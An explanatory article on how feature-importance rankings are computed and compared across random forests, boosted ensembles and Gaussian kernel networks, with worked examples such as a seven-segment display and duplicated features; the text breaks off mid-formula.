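# Comparing feature-importance rankings across model families and checking them against known answers

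## What a feature-importance ranking claims

A feature-importance ranking orders the input variables of a dataset by how much each one matters for predicting an outcome. The dataset is usually a table in which each row is an example, such as a patient, a loan or an image, and each column holds one measurement. The input columns are the features, such as a patient's blood pressure, an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel. The column to predict is the target. A model is a rule that guesses an example's target from its features. During training, an algorithm adjusts that rule until its guesses fit examples with known targets.

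A model family is a group of models that learn in the same way. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, each a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the features. A boosted ensemble also consists of trees but adds them one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A Gaussian kernel network predicts from the distances between an example and a set of reference points, and an ordinary neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions.

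A flexible model can memorise its training examples, so researchers measure its test accuracy, the share of examples held back from training that it classifies correctly. D'Agostino, Ilievski and Shoemaker (2023), in *Learning Active Subspaces and Discovering Important Features*, trained several model families on 1,000 credit records with 20 features each. Their random forest classified nearly all of its training examples correctly, but only 76.0 percent of the held-back ones. Test accuracy was 76.4 percent for a boosted ensemble, 76.0 percent for a Gaussian kernel network and 74.4 percent for a plain neural network. Scores this close give little reason to trust one model's ranking over another's.

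Most ranking methods start by giving every feature a score. *A Novel Evaluation Methodology for Supervised Feature Ranking Algorithms* (Overschie, 2021) gives the example of three features that score 0.20, 0.80 and 0. If these are features A, B and C, the ranking is B, A, C. The ranking keeps the order of the scores but not the distances between them, so scores of 0.49, 0.51 and 0 would produce the same ranking. People use such rankings to drop weak features from a dataset and to understand what a model has learned.

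A score can also measure a feature's importance to a single prediction. If a model uses blood pressure only for patients over 60, blood pressure doesn't affect the prediction for a 40-year-old, but it may still be the most important feature over the whole dataset. To produce a ranking for the whole dataset (a global ranking), researchers often average the absolute values of each feature's scores across predictions. Otherwise, a feature that raised the prediction for half of the patients and lowered it for the rest could average to zero.

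### Claims about the model, the data and causes

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, describe a data scientist with 731 days of bike-rental records and 12 features. She trains a random forest that accounts for 90 percent of the variance in the test data. She then scores each feature in two ways, by shuffling its values and by retraining the forest without it. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began among the top six, but in different orders. Changing the model has a similar effect. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) applied one scoring method to four models of the same housing data and got meaningfully different importances from each.

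These calculations can all be correct, because "important" can mean several things. The narrowest claim is that a particular trained model uses a particular feature. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines exactly when this claim is false. A feature is unimportant to a model *f* if changing that feature, with all the others held fixed, never changes the output of *f*. The definition does not involve the target, so the claim can be true of a model that predicts badly.

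A ranking may instead claim that a feature in the data carries information about the target, regardless of how any particular model uses it. In the weaker form of this claim, knowing the feature on its own helps to predict the target. In the stricter form, it helps even when all the other features are already known. Raskutti and colleagues write the corresponding cases of zero importance as I(X;Y) = 0 and I(X;Y | rest) = 0, where X is the feature, Y is the target, and I is mutual information, which is zero exactly when X carries no information about Y.

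Comparisons between model families often measure something between a feature's importance to one fitted model and its importance in the process that generated the data. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish both from a feature's importance to a learning method, which they estimate by retraining on many samples of the data. A feature that one random forest happens to rely on may matter little to random forests in general. To estimate importance in the data-generating process, an analyst has to approximate the best possible predictor, usually by searching over several families or combining them.

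The most ambitious claim is that changing the feature in the world would change the target. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect as the average target after setting the feature to a high value minus the average target after setting it to a low one. In five small artificial systems, it compares this effect with SHAP importance, the average size of a feature's share of each prediction under rules from game theory. In one system, the target causes the feature, much as an infection causes a cough, so the feature predicts the target well but changing it would not affect the target. In another, a feature X₁ acts on the target only through an intermediate feature X₂. Changing X₁ would have a large effect, but X₁ gets a low importance score because the model already has X₂ as an input.

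So a feature's score, high or low, does not show whether the feature causes the target. *Feature salience* (2026) says that ordinary models are not built to separate causes of the target from its effects or from features that merely share a cause with it, and that importance methods also credit suppressors, which carry no information about the target by themselves but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Applied researchers often overlook this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal readings from published papers, including the statement that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon", and finds that no standard method supports them without strong extra assumptions. Causal readings are easier to support when an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random. Raskutti and colleagues prove that such a feature is unrelated to the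 target exactly when it has no effect on it. But most tables used to compute importance rankings do not come from randomised experiments.

### Two copies of one feature

The claims about the model and about the data come apart in a very small example. Suppose a table contains the same temperature reading twice, in columns X₁ and X₂, and the target Y equals that temperature. Take any number *a* and consider the model

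f = a·X₁ + (1 − a)·X₂.

Since X₁ and X₂ are always equal, f equals Y for every choice of *a*. With *a* = 1 the model uses only X₁, so a ranking that is correct about the model puts X₁ at the top and gives X₂ a score of zero. With *a* = 0 the ranking is reversed, and with *a* = ½ the features tie. All of these models predict Y perfectly on both the training and test examples, because the two columns are identical in the test examples too.

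The data have not changed. Either column alone determines the target, so adding the other provides no further information. "X₂ has zero importance" is therefore true of the model with *a* = 1, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that X₂ contains no information about Y.

Raskutti and colleagues work through the case of *a* = ½. Here f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1, so the output changes with X₁ while X₂ stays fixed, and the model does use X₁. But no row of the table could contain the pair (2, 0). These models differ only on inputs that never occur, so more data of the same kind would not settle which ranking to prefer. Raskutti and colleagues also prove that the model claim and the stricter data claim agree when the target follows from the features without noise, the model is that exact rule, the feature in question can vary freely given the others, and some technical smoothness conditions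 hold. Duplicate columns violate the free-variation condition, and near-duplicates come close to violating it.

Exact copies of a feature are rare in practice, but close substitutes are common, and they make the distinction matter. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi, 2024) describes a researcher testing for racial bias. A model may not use race because home address and medical history stand in for it. Its importance ranking then gives the illusion of no bias, even though the data are heavily biased.

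A model can also make the opposite error and use features that carry no information about the target. Ewald and colleagues built a dataset in which X₂ was an almost exact copy of X₁ and neither was related to the target, but their linear model still contained the term 0.36·X₁ − 0.36·X₂. The two halves cancel as long as the copies agree, so the term did not noticeably worsen the predictions. Shuffling either column broke the cancellation and made the predictions worse, so both features appeared important.

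The claim a user should want from a ranking depends on how they will use it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of the Shapley value, the game-theoretic share behind SHAP importance. One breaks the links between features and credits only those the model uses, while the other keeps the links and spreads credit to correlated features. They trained a linear model to predict deaths using age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The version that keeps the links still gave body mass index some credit.

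They then tried both versions on two tasks. For loan applicants, they replaced each applicant's top-ranked features with average values and tracked the predicted risk of default. The version that is true to the model lowered the risk much faster, which is what a rejected applicant would care about. For the other task, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The version that is true to the data recovered more of the 40. The results are persuasive for linear models, the only kind tested, but don't show how large the difference would be for forests or neural networks.

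### Relevant, redundant and correlated features

A feature is relevant if it carries information about the target, either alone or together with other features. Ewald and colleagues describe an example of the second kind, in which two fair coins are tossed and the target is whether they show different faces. The two coins together determine the target, but neither carries any information about it alone, so a method that examined features one at a time would discard both.

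A relevant feature is redundant if other features already supply its information. In another of their examples, the target equals X₁, and X₂ is X₁ plus a little noise. X₂ helps predict the target only when X₁ is unavailable, but X₁ still improves predictions when X₂ is available. If the two features are exact copies, an analyst can delete either one without losing information, but deleting both loses all of it. A claim that a feature is redundant must therefore specify which other features are available.

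Two features are correlated if their values tend to rise and fall together or to move in opposite directions. Correlation does not depend on the target. Correlated features are often redundant, but not always. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) varies the correlation between the two inputs in a version of the coin puzzle. The correct importance of each input stays at one half, however strong the correlation, because a predictor always needs both.

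How high a redundant feature should rank depends on the question being asked. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. The doctor may ask which markers are associated with a disease, which ones the clinic cannot do without, or whether some chosen set of markers could replace another. Each question needs its own score. A clinic that wants a short, cheap test panel has reason to rank a redundant marker low, while a biologist may have reason to rank it high. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) argues for the high ranking in the case of genes, which often act in groups and vary together, so several genes in a group can each deserve credit for the same signal.

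### Where a known answer comes from

Checking whether a ranking is right requires a ground truth, an answer about which features matter that is known independently of the ranking. De Marchi and colleagues observe that the true relationship between features and target is generally unknown outside simulated data. High test accuracy is not a substitute for a ground truth, as the two temperature columns show.

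Researchers have found several ways around this. They can build data with a formula that fixes which features determine the target. They can add features to real data, such as columns of random numbers (Overschie calls these probes), which a sound ranking should place at the bottom. They can query a simulator. D'Agostino and colleagues nudged the inputs of a ship-hull simulation at 84 points and averaged the size of the resulting changes in its output. They can ask experts. For lung scans, *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used outlines from up to four radiologists and accepted a nodule if at least half of them agreed on it. When the examples are images, researchers can also inspect them to see where the classes differ.

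These answers test different claims. An expert's outline marks signs of the disease, but a model may reach its diagnosis from something else in the scan, such as a scanner artefact. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness, whether an importance map reflects what the model does, separately from alignment, whether the map matches the human answer. A map that highlights the artefact may accurately describe a bad model. Disagreement with a ground truth can mean that the ranking misdescribes the model, that the model relies on the wrong features, or, where features are redundant, that it relies on a harmless substitute.

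These possibilities are easy to inspect in a small task from D'Agostino and colleagues, who trained models to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in 357 images. Each image is an 8-by-8 grid whose 64 pixels are the features. A reader can compare the pixels each model ranks highest with those where the two digits visibly differ on average, although that difference is only a partial ground truth.

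## How random forests and gradient boosting score features

Random forests and boosted ensembles both produce importance scores as a by-product of training, based on the splits in their decision trees. Suppose a tree has to separate ten images of handwritten digits, five 3s and five 8s. The training algorithm tries questions such as "is this pixel brighter than 7?" for each pixel and each useful threshold. It keeps the question that leaves the two resulting groups of images, called nodes, least mixed, then repeats the search inside each node.

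Classification trees often measure the mixing by Gini impurity. For two classes this is 2·p₃·p₈, where p₃ and p₈ are the shares of 3s and 8s in the node. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, explain it as an error rate: if you label an image by copying the label of a randomly drawn image from the same node, the impurity is how often you will be wrong. With five 3s and five 8s it is 0.5. If a question sends four 8s and one 3 to the left, and one 8 and four 3s to the right, each side has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The decrease is

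Δi = i(node) − p_L·i(left) − p_R·i(right),

where i is the impurity and p_L and p_R are the shares of the node's images that go left and right. Here Δi = 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. Some trees use Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, in place of Gini impurity. When the target is a number, trees use its variance.

### Training the trees independently or in sequence

A random forest needs trees that differ from one another. Biau and Scornet describe two sources of randomness in the original algorithm, which Leo Breiman published in 2001. For each tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of the training examples, usually with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. At each node, it picks a few features at random and finds the best split among them. The R package randomForest grows 500 trees by default, and the usual advice for classification is to consider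 √p of the p features at each node. With 64 pixels, each node considers eight, so a pixel that is only second best over the whole image will still win many splits. The trees don't depend on one another, so a computer can train them in parallel.

Boosting has to train its trees in sequence because each tree learns to predict the ensemble's remaining errors from the features. Suppose the target is a number and the ensemble starts by guessing 6 for every example. An example whose true value is 10 has an error of 4. If the first tree predicts an error of 3 for this example, the ensemble adds a fraction of that, say a tenth, and its guess rises to 6.3. The next tree trains on the remaining error of 3.7. A feature that explains part of the target early therefore leaves less for features with similar information to explain later. With two classes, coded 0 and 1, the error is usually the label minus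 the ensemble's current probability.

### Scores from the splits

Impurity importance (MDI) adds up the decreases from all splits on a feature and weights each by the share of the training examples that reached the node:

MDI(X) = (1/T) · Σ p(t)·Δi(t), summed over every node t, in all T trees, that splits on X.

If the ten digits above came from a training set of 200 images, splitting them would add 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009 to that tree's total for the pixel used in the split.

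Boosting libraries usually offer two scores. Gain importance sums the reduction in training loss:

Gain(X) = Σ (loss before the split − loss after it), over every split on X in every tree.

For squared error, this is the decrease in variance multiplied by the number of examples in the node, calculated on the errors left by earlier trees. Libraries add constants and complexity penalties. The other score, the split count, is the number of times the ensemble splits on X. Every split counts equally, even though a split in the three-hundredth tree, where little error remains, may have a gain thousands of times smaller than the first split of the first tree.

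### Scores that work for any model

Permutation importance ignores the inside of the model. An analyst measures the model's accuracy, shuffles one column of the data among the examples, and measures again:

PI(X) = accuracy on the data − accuracy after shuffling X.

If shuffling a feature's values lowers a model's accuracy from 95 to 80 percent, the feature's permutation importance is 0.15. For random forests, Breiman proposed measuring this drop on the examples left out of each tree's random sample, so that the score would reflect performance on data the tree had not seen.

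SHAP importance starts from a single prediction. Imagine revealing an example's features to the model one at a time in a random order, and noting how far each revelation moves the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is its average movement over all orders:

φ(X) = Σ_S [ |S|!·(p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S with X) − v(S) ].

Here S runs over all sets of features that exclude X, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when it knows only the values in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before X in a random ordering. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) lists the rules that single out this formula. The features' shares must add up to the whole, interchangeable features must get equal shares, and a feature that never changes anything must get nothing.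 If a feature contributes at least as much to every set in one game as in another, its share in the first game must be at least as large. A program called TreeSHAP computes the values quickly for trees. Averaging their absolute sizes over many predictions gives the global score.

### What impurity importance estimates

Breiman proposed impurity importance as a heuristic, and for years nobody knew what quantity it estimated. In 2013, Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, answered the question for an idealised forest. Its features are all categorical, and a node has one branch for each value of its feature. Each node picks its feature completely at random from those not yet used above it, and each tree grows until it has used them all. With unlimited trees and data, and entropy as the impurity, their theorem can be written as

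Imp(X) = (1/p) · Σₖ [ average of I(X; Y | B) over all sets B of k other features ], for k = 0 to p − 1.

I(X; Y | B) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that X adds about the target Y given the features in B. The formula reflects how a completely random tree grows, with X equally likely to appear at any depth, below a random selection of the other features.

The k = 0 term measures the weaker data claim, the information X carries about Y on its own, and the k = p − 1 term measures the stricter one, the information X adds to all the other features. Impurity importance averages these two terms with all the terms in between. Louppe and colleagues also proved that the importances add up to the total information the features carry about Y, that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, and that adding irrelevant features changes no other score. Sutera and colleagues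 later noticed that the formula is a Shapley value in which the players are the features and the worth of a set of features is the information it carries about Y.

At each node, an ordinary random forest compares several candidate features and splits on the best, so a slightly weaker feature can lose every comparison. Louppe and colleagues call this masking. In their example, X₁ determines Y, and X₂ is a slightly noisy copy of X₁. Trees that choose features completely at random score the two almost equally. If the algorithm always compares both, it splits on X₁ at the top of every tree, which leaves nothing to explain, so X₂ scores zero. Adding an irrelevant third feature while still comparing two candidates raises the score of X₂, because X₂ is sometimes compared only with the irrelevant feature. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that impurity importance in practice doesn't measure any single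 kind of relevance. The score depends on association, redundancy and the algorithm's settings.

For numerical targets and continuous features, Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, found a case in which the score has a clean meaning. Suppose the target is a sum of separate effects plus noise,

Y = m₁(X₁) + m₂(X₂) + … + noise,

and the features are independent of each other. Then, with enough data and trees of limited depth, the impurity importance of each feature approaches the variance of its own effect. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a linear effect α·X, that variance is α²/12. Coefficients of 6 and 3 give importances of 3 and 0.75, so doubling a coefficient quadruples the score. Permutation importance, measured by squared error, has the same target up to a factor of two.

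Scornet's formula also helps in judging experiments. Yasodhara, Asgarian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Trustworthiness of Tree Ensemble Explainability Methods*, generated 300 examples with five features and ranked the features by the size of their coefficients. They then trained XGBoost, a popular boosting library. Its gain scores ranked the top feature first in 44 percent of runs, and SHAP did so in 50 percent. However, about half of the features were binary, and a binary feature that is 1 half of the time has three times the variance of a feature with the same coefficient that is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In some of the runs where the scores disagreed with the coefficient ranking, the scores may have been more accurate.

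When features depend on each other, their importance scores no longer separate cleanly. Scornet analysed two features with equal effects and a correlation of 0.75, and showed that two equally valid trees can divide the credit very differently. The formulas imply that a feature can score about 0.27 in one tree and 0.02 in the other, depending on which of the two the tree splits on first. Split order also matters when features interact. If the target is a product of the features, the feature that a tree splits on second can score higher than the one it splits on first. In both cases, Scornet recommends averaging over many shallow trees.

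### The seven-segment display

A seven-segment display, like the one on a pocket calculator, is a small enough example to check by hand. Louppe and colleagues treated the segments as features and the ten digits as equally likely. In the table, ● means a segment is lit for that digit and ○ means it is dark. The last two columns give each segment's impurity importance in bits, first for trees that split on random segments and then for trees that always split on the best of all seven.

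| Segment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Random choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 0.412 | 0.306 |
| Upper left | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● | 0.581 | 0.799 |
| Upper right | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | 0.531 | 0.475 |
| Middle | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● | 0.542 | 0.412 |
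| Lower left | ● | ○ | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ○ | ● | ○ | 0.656 | 0.835 |
| Lower right | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 0.225 | 0.120 |
| Bottom | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● | 0.372 | 0.372 |

Both columns of scores add up to 3.32 bits, the information needed to pick one digit out of ten. The lower right segment has the lowest score because it is lit for every digit except 2. The bottom segment is quite informative on its own, but it matches the top one for every digit except 7, so it adds little once the top one is known.

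Always splitting on the best segment changes the ranking. The upper left and lower left segments divide the ten digits most evenly, into groups of six and four, so one of them always comes first in the tree and both gain importance. Lower in the ranking, the upper right segment overtakes the middle one and the bottom overtakes the top. Sutera and colleagues saw the same shift towards a few dominant segments in global TreeSHAP scores. SHAP scores are computed from the trained trees, so a segment that those trees rarely use also ranks low in SHAP.

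Now keep only the 3s and the 8s, in equal numbers. Five segments are lit for both digits and carry no information. The upper left and lower left segments are dark for a 3 and lit for an 8, so either one settles the class by itself. There is one bit to explain. By the theorem the five constant segments drop out, and each of the other two scores

½ · I(X;Y) + ½ · I(X;Y | the other segment) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 bit.

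The upper left segment comes before the lower left one in half of the completely random trees and after it in the other half. Whichever comes first gets credit for the whole bit.

Boosting can instead credit only one of the two segments, even though they are equally informative. At the first split they have the same gain. If the program scans the features in order and replaces its current best only when it finds something strictly better, it chooses the upper left segment. Each tree corrects only a fraction of the error, so the two segments tie again on what remains, and the program breaks the tie the same way each time. After hundreds of trees, the upper left segment has all the gain and the lower left has none. Drawing a random subset of features for each tree would spread the credit, and random tie-breaking could reverse the ranking from one training run to the next.

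The choice of score matters too, even for one fixed model. In a forest of 500 one-split trees, 249 might happen to use the upper left segment and 251 the lower left. Shuffling the upper left segment gives about half of the images a wrong value there, and 249 trees misclassify those images, but the other 251 outvote them and accuracy stays perfect. Shuffling the lower left segment causes 251 trees to err, and accuracy falls to about 50 percent. SHAP, applied to the share of trees that vote for 8, gives the two segments nearly equal scores.

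| Model and score | Upper left | Lower left |
|---|---|---|
| Completely random trees, impurity importance | 0.5 bit | 0.5 bit |
| Boosting with fixed tie-breaking, share of gain | 100% | 0% |
| Forest of 249 and 251 trees, permutation importance | 0 | about 0.5 |
| The same forest, SHAP importance | 0.249 | 0.251 |

The permutation scores are extreme because they are based only on the forest's final decision. The R package randomForest instead averages the loss of accuracy over individual trees, which would give each segment about 0.25 before any rescaling.

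### Features with many possible split points

The segments are all binary, so each allows only one split. In most tables, the number of possible splits varies more between features. Among 1,000 patients, a blood measurement with no repeated values allows 999 thresholds, while a yes-or-no question about smoking allows one. With 999 thresholds to try, the search is far more likely to find one that fits the noise.

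Researchers have seen this bias in experiments for decades. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, proved it for the standard tree algorithm. If no feature is related to the target, the probability that the first split uses a continuous feature instead of a categorical one approaches 1 as the dataset grows. They also analyzed a case with real effects, Y = X + Z + noise, where X is continuous and Z is either −1 or 1. X, Z and the noise each have variance 1, so X and Z matter equally. A tree can split on Z only once along any branch, and that split removes Z's one unit of variance. If the tree grows until no variance is left, all the other splits must use X, so X is credited with two of the three units, its own and the noise's.

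Their remedy is to add a tiny random number to every categorical value before training. This keeps the categories separate but gives every feature the same number of possible split points. In simulations with 200 examples, 25 continuous features and 25 binary ones, ordinary forests ranked a randomly chosen relevant feature above a randomly chosen irrelevant one 71 to 80 percent of the time across four settings. With the added noise, forests did so 86 to 94 percent of the time. The noise hardly changed XGBoost's rankings.

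Another test used data with 425 features on 306 patients with bladder cancer. Cancer stage, which has three levels here, is an established predictor of survival, yet its median rank was 36 in ordinary forests and 1 in forests with the added noise. On 51 other datasets, the noise left prediction errors essentially unchanged. Adding noise is therefore an easy but partial fix. In the example with X and Z, it raises Z's share to one half because both features now absorb equal parts of the noise. The noise is still in the scores, and a feature with no effect can still score above zero.

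Removing this bias requires examples that the tree did not train on. In *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, Zhou and Hooker keep the splits but measure their improvement on such examples, where a split that only fitted noise brings no improvement on average. In the bladder cancer data, this method gave cancer stage a median rank of 2.5. Another precaution is to stop growing the trees early. Scornet showed that the importances from fully grown trees add up to the explainable variance plus all of the noise variance, and advised against ever using such trees to measure importance. Classification forests usually grow their trees fully because it helps the predictions.

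SHAP values are also biased when they are computed on the examples used to build the trees, as Loecher (2020) points out in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*. Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, generated 5,000 examples with three relevant features and three irrelevant continuous ones. XGBoost's own scores gave the irrelevant features 3 percent of the importance, and SHAP gave them 20 percent. With twice as much noise, the figures were 10 and 32 percent. Their company makes a competing method, which did best in the test. Part of the gap arises because gain for a numerical target measures squared errors, while SHAP importance averages absolute values, and a contribution a tenth as large as another is only a hundredth as large when squared. A ranking depends only on order, and on average both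 scores still put the three relevant features on top.

### Unrealistic inputs from shuffling

Permutation importance on held-out data doesn't reward features for fitting noise, and the documentation of one forest library, NeuroData's *Oblique Random Forests*, recommends it for that reason. But shuffling a feature can create inputs unlike any in the training data. In the example of 3s and 8s on the display, shuffling the upper left segment lights it in some 3s, which makes them 9s, and turns it off in some 8s, which makes a shape that is no digit. Neither pattern was in the training data, and nothing in that data determined how the model should respond to them. A high or low score may therefore reflect how the model happens to extend its rule to such cases.

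*TRIP* (2025) describes two remedies. One is to shuffle a feature only among examples that are alike in the other features (conditional permutation). The other is to remove the feature, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy falls. Neither tests the model on impossible inputs, but unlike ordinary shuffling, both measure only what a feature adds to the others. Among 3s and 8s with the same lower left segment, the upper left segment never varies, so conditional shuffling changes nothing and the score is zero. Retraining without the upper left segment doesn't reduce accuracy either. The same is true of the lower left segment, so both features score zero even though each is enough to tell a 3 from an 8. These scores are right for deciding which single measurement to drop, but they are a poor guide to where 3s and 8s differ. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since a table with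 64 features needs 64 additional models for one ranking.

### Software defaults

Many users call their library's importance function without choosing a score, so the score they get depends on the library and the function. According to *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023), forests in the Python library scikit-learn return impurity importance by default. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* for version 0.80 lists five types of score, and its function `get_score` returns the split count by default. The "gain" type is the average gain per split, while "total_gain" is the sum. The same model trained through XGBoost's scikit-learn-style interface returns average gain by default, according to MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python*.

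LightGBM, another boosting library, uses the word "gain" differently. In its Python code, *Configure choice of feature_importance_ in sklearn API* makes split count the default and defines "gain" as the total. In R, *lgb.importance* returns both total gain and split frequency.

This can matter a lot. In an invented example, a boosted ensemble splits once on feature A with a gain of 60, thirty times on B with a gain of 3 per split, and four times on C with a gain of 25 per split.

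| Feature | Split count | Average gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| C | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| Ranking | B, C, A | A, C, B | C, B, A |

Each score ranks a different feature first, although the model is the same. A pattern like B's is common for continuous features because a tree can split on them repeatedly at new thresholds, while it can split on a binary feature such as A only once along a branch. The split count therefore has its own bias towards features with many values. According to LightGBM's *Features*, LightGBM sorts continuous values into bins before training. This limits the number of thresholds but still leaves a continuous feature with many more than a binary one.

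By default, the R package randomForest rescales permutation importance. Scornet notes that the rescaled score depends on the sample size and on the number of trees, which the user picks arbitrarily. The unscaled score avoids this. For the boosting libraries, it helps to set the importance type explicitly, use total gain to add up each feature's contribution to the fit, and report the type and library version with the ranking. Otherwise, a comparison may use summed impurity decreases for the forest and split counts for the boosted ensemble, and a difference between the two scores will look like a difference between the models.

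## How Gaussian kernel networks and other neural networks score features

Importance scores for neural networks come from the sizes of learned weights or from slopes, which measure how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. Unlike decision trees, these networks have no splits to add up. A Gaussian kernel network with a learned distance measure contains a weight matrix that describes its sensitivity to each feature, but there are several ways to derive a ranking from that matrix.

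### Building a Gaussian kernel network

Researchers call the reference points of a Gaussian kernel network its centres. Each centre c_m has a bump that equals 1 at the centre and fades with distance, and a weight w_m that sets the bump's height and sign. The output adds up the bumps:

f(x) = Σ_m w_m · exp(−½·d²(x, c_m)).

To tell 3s from 8s, for example, the network could give positive weights to centres that resemble 8s and negative weights to those that resemble 3s.

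The standard version computes d² by adding the squared differences in all the features. Every feature then counts equally, so the distance measure contains no ranking. D'Agostino and colleagues instead use

d²(x, c) = (x − c)ᵀ P (x − c),

where P, the precision matrix, has one row and one column for each feature. The training algorithm learns P along with the weights. With two features that differ from the centre by a and b, the formula becomes P₁₁a² + 2P₁₂ab + P₂₂b². The diagonal entries P₁₁ and P₂₂ set how fast a bump fades along each feature, and P₁₂ makes the effect of one difference depend on the other.

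With P = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], raising both features by one unit from the centre makes d² equal to 6, and the bump falls from 1 to 0.05. Raising one feature and lowering the other by one unit makes d² equal to 2, and the bump falls only to 0.37. A network with this matrix responds more to changes in the sum of the two features than to changes in their difference.

A squared distance can't be negative, so the algorithm adjusts an upper triangular matrix U and sets P = UᵀU, which rules negative values out. The centres can come from k-means, a clustering algorithm that groups similar examples and returns the average of each group, or the network can learn them too. D'Agostino and colleagues used k-means centres for the 3s and 8s. For a numerical target, training then minimises

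½·Σ_n (y_n − f(x_n))² + ½·λ_u·‖U‖² + ½·λ_w·‖w‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The other two penalize the squared entries of U and the squared weights. D'Agostino and colleagues chose the strengths of these penalties, λ_u and λ_w, by cross-validation. With 64 pixels, U has 2,080 adjustable entries, nearly six times the number of images. Without penalties, they sometimes got large entries in P and a function with very sharp peaks. The penalty on U usually mattered more than the weight penalty. For the digits and several other datasets, the best setting had λ_w = 0.

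The penalty on U also affects the ranking. The squared entries of U add up to the sum of P's diagonal, so the penalty directly discourages sensitivity to the features. For example, a pixel with the same brightness in every image never contributes to a distance, so its entries in P don't affect the training error. The penalty shrinks those entries to zero, whereas they would otherwise keep their initial values.

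The penalty also determines how the network treats exact copies, such as the upper left and lower left segments of the calculator display when the only digits are 3 and 8. Suppose the predictions require d² to grow as c·a² when both copies change by a. Using one copy alone requires a diagonal entry of c. Setting all four entries for the pair to c/4 gives the same distances, but the diagonal entries add up to c/2. This is the smallest possible sum, so the penalty favours equal scores for the two copies, whereas boosting with fixed tie-breaking gave all the credit to one.

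### Reading a ranking from the matrix

D'Agostino and colleagues get their ranking from the eigenvectors of P. An eigenvector v_k is a direction that P stretches without turning, so that P·v_k = g_k·v_k, and the eigenvalue g_k is the amount of stretching. A large eigenvalue marks a direction in which the bumps fade quickly. The score of feature d is

score(X_d) = Σ_k g_k · |v_dk|,

where v_dk is the d-th entry of the k-th eigenvector, scaled to length 1. The formula uses absolute values because v_k and −v_k describe the same direction. D'Agostino and colleagues then rescale the scores to lie between zero and one, which doesn't change their order.

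For P = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The first eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71), in which the features rise together, and the second is (0.71, −0.71), in which they move in opposite directions. Each feature scores 3 × 0.71 + 1 × 0.71 = 2.83. The scores should be equal because swapping the features leaves P unchanged.

The formula has a flaw that appears when eigenvalues repeat. The following calculation is worked out here and does not come from D'Agostino and colleagues. Let P be the 3-by-3 identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It treats the three features identically. Every direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, so any three perpendicular directions of length 1 are a valid set. Two of the possible choices are:

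| Eigenvectors | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ | Score of X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0), (0.71, −0.71, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

With the first choice all three features tie, and with the second X₃ comes last. The matrix and the model's predictions are the same in both cases, so the formula doesn't define a ranking here, and the result depends on the numerical routine that computes the eigenvectors.

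Exact ties are unlikely after training on real data, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. If the entry of P linking X₁ and X₂ is 0.001 instead of zero, the eigenvalues become 1.001, 1 and 0.999. The eigenvectors are then unique apart from their signs, and the scores are 1.41, 1.41 and 1. If the 0.001 links X₂ and X₃ instead, the scores are 1, 1.41 and 1.41, so X₁ drops from joint first to last.

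How much this matters depends on the eigenvalues. Repeated zeros are harmless because the formula multiplies those eigenvectors by zero. A single dominant eigenvalue is also safe, and D'Agostino and colleagues found only one eigenvalue clearly above zero for the 3s and 8s. The risk is greater in one of their artificial problems, where the best prediction depends on the sum of the squares of four features. Rotating those features among themselves doesn't change the sum, so four eigenvalues should be nearly equal. If they all equal g, each of the four features can score anywhere from g to 2g. The formula can still separate the four from irrelevant features with eigenvalues near zero, but the order of those four would mean little.

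Ranking features by the diagonal of P avoids the problem. The diagonal can be written in terms of the same eigenvectors,

P_dd = Σ_k g_k · v_dk²,

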